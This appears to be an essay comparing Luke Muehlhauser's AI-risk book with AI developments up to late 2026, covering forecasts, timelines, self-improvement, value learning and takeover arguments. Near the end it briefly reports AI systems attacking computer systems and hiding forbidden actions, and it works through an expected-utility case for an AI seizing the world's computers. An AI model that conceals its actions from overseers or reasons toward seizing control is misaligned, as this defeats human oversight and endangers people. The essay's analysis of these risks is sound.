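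Muehlhauser explicitly changed his mind about Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early sceptic who attacked AI in a 1965 report. He had suspected that AI researchers were right to ignore Dreyfus, but after reading the report he found its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He could not be sure that the report would have persuaded him at the time.

He also doubted the collection of predictions that he and others had been using. Of its 65 forecasts, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He counts 29 forecasts from other sources, but the total requires 19.) Because 70% of the forecasts came from these three groups and MIRI's contractors had done the search, he thought the patterns in the data could not support strong conclusions.

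Three years later, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asked whether people can forecast anything ten or more years ahead. He examined past forecasting exercises and found that he could learn little from them. Forecasts were often too vague to be proved wrong, and forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check because the relevant facts were hard to find, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. His conclusion is more modest than the claim that experts forecast badly, because nobody had kept records that could settle the matter.

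### The forecasts against events

Forecasters have since kept better records, at least over short periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

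Todd included his own forecasts. His examples use FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. They also use the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a person.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
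| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% task length | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

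Todd blames some of his errors on how he read test scores. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the same rate of progress would later take it from 10% to 20%, not to the 12% he was inclined to expect. Like most forecasters, he was right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

Forecasts were more accurate over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests, but they underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 percentage points.

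Specialists with detailed models have also revised their dates sharply. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident.

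Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) greatly changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were responding to an estimate that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

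Muehlhauser's caution has held up fairly well. His confident prediction that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years was correct. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, that will be just inside the early end of his 10-to-120-year interval, though outside the 15-to-90-year one he said he might equally have given. The sudden change in November 2026 supports his view that such estimates are unstable.

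But his interval was so wide that almost any outcome would have fitted it, and people deciding what to fund need a narrower one. The usual correction for optimism also now looks mistaken. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argued that experts probably underestimated the time to human-level AI, perhaps by decades, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. The median in its collection of public predictions was 2037. If Lifland and colleagues are right, moving that date later to correct for optimism made it less accurate.

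Predictions of when advanced AI will arrive also affect where donors put their money. In the forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a critic claims that Open Philanthropy had bad AI timelines, underestimated the danger, and let both errors control its funding. The critic invites readers to refute this. The criticism concerns the whole organisation, and Muehlhauser's published interval did allow for AI arriving early.

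### The remedies in the book

Muehlhauser's plan to get safety research ahead is differential intellectual progress. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, he illustrates it with four technical problems researchers could work on.

One is how an agent can trust a modified version of itself. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that an action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster program that uses the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot work out in advance everything the new program will do, so it wants a general guarantee that whatever the program proves safe really is safe. For every statement φ of the form "this action is safe", T would have to prove

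□φ → φ,

where □φ means "T proves φ". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system of this kind can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. The guarantee is therefore available only for actions that T can prove safe anyway, and the agent cannot have it in general. It could trust a successor that used weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

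This is a real obstacle for an agent that demands proof. A machine that relies on probabilities and tests, as people do, could accept a successor without proof. But it would risk an error at each change, and Muehlhauser is concerned with a machine that changes itself many times.

Another of the four problems arises when an agent's picture of the world changes. Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. A machine told to store as much caloric as possible would have to decide what its goal meant once it learned that no such fluid exists. Muehlhauser also asks how to derive good goals from what people want, either with better methods for learning preferences or by letting people reflect on their values for a very long time. The remaining problem is what to do if nobody settles these moral questions before AI arrives. He mentions Nick Bostrom's proposal that delegates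 representing rival moral theories bargain in a kind of parliament.

The chapter also lists strategic questions, such as which technologies deserve funding and how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. Muehlhauser advises readers who want to act at once to donate to groups such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. He also asks them to persuade others to take AI safety seriously, especially AI researchers, philanthropists, talented young people and influential people.

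### From mathematics to policy

At Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser came to work mainly on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The grant was about a hundred times what MIRI spent in 2009.

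In "A personal take on longtermist AI governance" (2021), Muehlhauser wrote that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. By 2023 he thought much had changed, and "12 tentative ideas for US AI policy" listed measures he tentatively favoured. They included licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of advanced chips, security and testing requirements, incident reporting, and a means of shutting down large training runs quickly.

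Muehlhauser stated that change himself. The larger move, from mathematics to policy, has to be inferred from his work, and it may partly reflect what his employer needed. It fits the book better than it first appears, because safety research can get ahead of capability research if either the first speeds up or the second slows down. The book stresses speeding up safety research, while licences and shutdown powers are ways to slow capability research. The 2023 list also includes public funding for research on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its designers intend, and this is close to the book's remedy.

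One of the two institutes he recommended, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in April 2024 after Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising funds for several years. The other, MIRI, announced in January 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would concentrate on policy and persuading the public instead. It also ended its work on agent foundations, the mathematical research that includes the problem of self-trust. Anyone who donated to MIRI on the book's advice in 2013 therefore funded research that MIRI later gave up as a main strategy.

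Muehlhauser also served on the board of Anthropic, a company founded in 2021 that builds advanced AI and studies how to make it safe. He left in May 2024, and Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, who had commented on the book's definition of intelligence, led the company's first large funding round.

The book describes safety and capability research as rivals in a race, and Anthropic does both. Supporters of this approach say that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a careful leading company can influence the others. Critics reply that it adds another competitor. By the book's standard, such a company helps only if it advances safety more than capability, which is very hard to measure. Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board suggests that he thought the approach could be worthwhile, but a director may also join a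 board to restrain a company. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that AI companies were not on track to align the automated researchers they expected in 2027, and called for an industry-wide pause.

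## How the book's claims compare with AI built since

In 2012 Muehlhauser and his critics were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Several of his claims can now be compared with working systems, and some have held up much better than others.

### Tasks that only humans did

In *Superstition in Retreat*, Muehlhauser named writing novels and doing science as things that feel like only humans could do them, and he expected machines to do both. Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, now write novel-length fiction on request. The quality of that fiction is a matter of taste, so the prediction about novels has no clear test.

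Mathematics offers a clearer one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, called an incredible accomplishment. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI wrote its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November.

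Machines can do original mathematics at the highest level, though the amount of human help varies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI got most of the several hundred results it released in October from a single prompt each, while Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, Anthropic's language model, to another famous proof. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof without a physical experiment, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

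Muehlhauser's other examples were chess and driving, at which he expected machines to be far ahead of people "in another twenty years", or by about 2032. Chess was a safe choice, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaZero later became superhuman at chess in less than 24 hours of practice, starting with only the rules. It then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, replies that those 24 hours drew on decades of work on hardware and algorithms.

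Driving took longer, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in several American cities in cars with no driver. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable roads. But the company chooses where its cars go, whereas a licensed human can drive almost anywhere. Muehlhauser's forecast has about six years left and looks likely to come true.

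He also called the human level "a minor pit stop", and quoted the novelist Vernor Vinge's view that computers would be as smart as humans "only briefly". The length of that period has varied by task. Chess programs were entering amateur tournaments in 1967 but took another thirty years to beat the world champion. Progress in mathematics was much faster. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested language models on high-school competition problems in 2021, the best solved fewer than one in ten. Five years later a model had solved a Millennium problem. Even five years gives people some time to study machines of roughly their own ability, but Muehlhauser's plan makes no use of that time.

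### How the machines work

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser lists near-ideal reasoning among the advantages that engineers can build into a machine. He called Bayesian decision networks "already a leading paradigm" for doing so. Such a network is a diagram of a choice. One node might hold the probability of rain, another the decision to take an umbrella, and a third how much the user likes each result. The program updates the probability as evidence arrives and picks the action with the highest expected utility. An engineer can find the node that holds a belief or a goal and change it.

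The field went another way. In autumn 2012, as the essays were coming to an end, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most researchers soon followed that approach. A large neural network is a long series of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its error, or loss, over N words is

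L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i, given the words before it).

The loss is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words that came next. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for behavior such as solving problems and being helpful. Developers describe the values and behavior they want in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and they use these documents in training. But they cannot write a value directly into the network, and nobody can identify a single weight that holds a goal.

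Muehlhauser also listed a machine's access to its own workings as an advantage. He wrote that machines could already inspect and edit their own algorithms, citing EURISKO as an example. EURISKO's rules were code that a person or a program could read. A language model could in principle overwrite its own weights, but it would not know which ones to change. Muehlhauser was more careful in *Intelligence Explosion*, where he said that most programs did not understand their own algorithms but that "one day they will".

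Interpretability researchers try to work out what trained networks are computing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand these mechanisms fully by breaking a network into parts that people can interpret. A complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, although the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from what Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

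Muehlhauser was wrong about the design, and machines still cannot read their own minds in the way he expected, though he set no deadline for his "one day". Goertzel was closer when he doubted that real minds run on explicit goals. But Muehlhauser's mistake strengthens his warning, because developers have to infer a trained network's goals from what it does and writes, whereas the owner of a decision network can look up its goal. Lindsey reports that inferring them is getting harder, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

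### The feedback loop

Muehlhauser pictured an AI that rewrites its own mental algorithms and so gets better at rewriting them. The process that has developed since is slower and involves more people. Language models write code and run experiments for the companies that make them, and the companies use the results to build the next model. Each round requires many chips and a training run, which outside estimates put at three or four months for the largest models. People also have to decide to go ahead with each round.

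There is now some evidence on whether this loop speeds up progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, describes a sharp bend in the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

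The bend shows that something changed at OpenAI, but AI research assistants are only one possible cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in 2026 and applied two years of human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Pretraining progress was therefore unusually slow before the bend, which makes the bend look sharper. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve, which also falls, and likewise stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

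METR examined the cause more directly, with access to confidential information, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot properly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

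*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a rival explanation. Its writer observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistants had caused a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. The public data fit this explanation well, but METR also saw evidence that is not public.

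Vinding's objection would apply even if METR is right. He quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 claim that a self-improving machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving", and answers that technology has always worked this way. In an example he borrows from the software engineer Ramez Naam, Intel uses computers to design its chips, and faster chips give it better computers for designing the next ones. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding adds that hardware and energy also limit progress. With a million times as many programmers, the industry would soon run short of both, so an intelligence explosion would need explosive growth across the whole economy.

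The best reply is that Intel's computers took over only some of the work. Human engineers still did the rest at human speed, and held back the whole process. An AI that can do all of a researcher's thinking removes that limit. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough calculation that takes Vinding's other limits into account. She treats progress in AI as the product of better software and more computing power for training. If the two had contributed equally and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model,

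rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments),

so with the same computers, software improves three times as fast only if researchers get nine times as much done. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

Her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the point in dispute. It also supports part of Vinding's case, since a tenfold gain in labour yields only a twofold gain in progress. But this kind of bottleneck slows the loop without stopping it. In the same formula, a million times as much labour would still make software progress a thousand times as fast. Vinding could answer that the square root is too generous and that at some point extra researchers without computers would add nothing,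 though nobody has measured where that point is.

EURISKO's improvements died out almost at once, while those at today's laboratories have continued. But an intelligence explosion also requires progress to keep getting faster, and so far there is evidence of only one or two increases in speed.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

Muehlhauser opens *Value is Complex and Fragile* with a friend who asked his assistant in India to find him a bicycle he could buy that day. She sent a list of bicycles from all over the world. When he said it had to be in Oxford, she sent expensive ones. When he asked for a cheap one, she sent children's bicycles, and when he asked for an adult's, she sent bicycles that needed repair. Muehlhauser writes that people usually understand each other better than this because they evolved together and share a common sense. A mind with a different design "wouldn't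 know what not to do". If you asked it to bake a cake, you would have to tell it to leave out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

Language models can recognize that squid doesn't belong in a cake, even though they did not evolve with us. They would also interpret the request for a bicycle better than the human assistant did. They learned to do this from human-written text, a possibility Muehlhauser did not consider.

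Matthew Barnett drew a larger conclusion in "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" (2023), a LessWrong post. MIRI's writers had long held that a central difficulty was specifying what people value in a form a machine could use. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came close to doing this because it could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person, and developers could consult its judgments directly. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out much easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI should therefore be somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that this made AI safe, or that MIRI had expected machines never to understand people.

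Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. MIRI had always expected a superhuman AI to understand human values, because understanding people is useful for almost any goal. The difficulty was making the AI want what people want, and human values have many parts to get right. MIRI had drawn this distinction before language models existed, for example in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who worked there.

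Each of them is half right as a reading of Muehlhauser's book. The line about not knowing what not to do is a claim about knowledge, and language models have refuted it. The claim that nobody could tell an AI which values to have, because nobody had decoded them, is also about knowledge. But the book also quotes Yudkowsky on the need for an AI that "shares all your judgment criteria", which concerns what the AI wants. Barnett's argument doesn't remove that requirement, though developers can now meet it more easily by using one model's judgment to train another. The remaining danger is that a model trained this way learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

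A model can also know what its developers want and still not do it. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An attempted cover-up suggests that the model knew its developers would object.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Not Built to Think About AI*, Muehlhauser's first example of a goal that would lead a superhuman AI to kill everyone was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude".

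The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the reasoning.

Nobody died, but this says little about Muehlhauser's argument, which concerns a machine that is far more capable than people and cares about nothing except the proof. Suppose such a machine has a probability p of finding the proof with the computers it has, and a higher probability q if it seizes all the computers in the world. The seizure succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, people switch the machine off. If a proof is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, seizing the computers has the higher expected utility when

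s × q > p.

Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.9. For a machine with a 1% chance of overpowering humanity, attacking yields 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is less than the 0.6 from not attacking, so it continues its mathematical work. For a machine with a 99% chance, attacking yields 0.891, so it attacks. Both machines have the same goal, so the weaker one's good behaviour is no evidence of how the stronger one will behave.

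Claude also differs from both machines because the proof was a task someone gave it, not the only thing it valued. In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude could not settle the hypothesis but found a lesser result. Claude stopped there, which a machine that cared only about the proof would have had no reason to do. It offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

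The episode counts against a careless version of the argument, in which giving a machine a task is the same as giving it an all-consuming goal. It also shows that a machine can help prove the Riemann hypothesis without being able to overpower humanity. Muehlhauser did not deny this, but his example makes it easy to assume that a machine with one ability also has the other.

### How MIRI restated its case

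In August 2025 MIRI published "The Problem", a new summary of its position by authors including Bensinger and Yudkowsky. It keeps most of the book's premises, namely that AI can surpass human intelligence, that a superhuman AI will probably pursue goals persistently, that those goals will probably be wrong, and that a machine with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

They gave a different reason to expect an AI to have the wrong goals. Muehlhauser had argued that nobody could write down what humans value. In 2025 they argued instead that developers who train an AI can neither choose its goals precisely nor inspect it to find out what they are. This argument fits neural networks, and Barnett's objection does not defeat it because it does not assume that the AI is ignorant of human values.

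MIRI's current case leaves out the book's chapters on rationality, its theorem about expected utility and its picture of utopia. It also drops the book's main remedy, that safety research should overtake capability research. MIRI now wants nobody to build superhuman AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and asks governments to enforce this.

Some readers who shared MIRI's worries complained that the essay still assumed a sudden leap. It said that AI vastly outstrips people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all, which is untrue of chess, essays and computer code. If machines stay near the human level for a few years, people can study them and put them to work on safety. Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI to a dragon raised in a city. However slowly it grows, one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and its owners will have only the lessons they learned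 when it was too small to try. His critics replied that lessons often carry over to new conditions, as when a machine built in America works in Australia, and that MIRI needs to explain why these would not.
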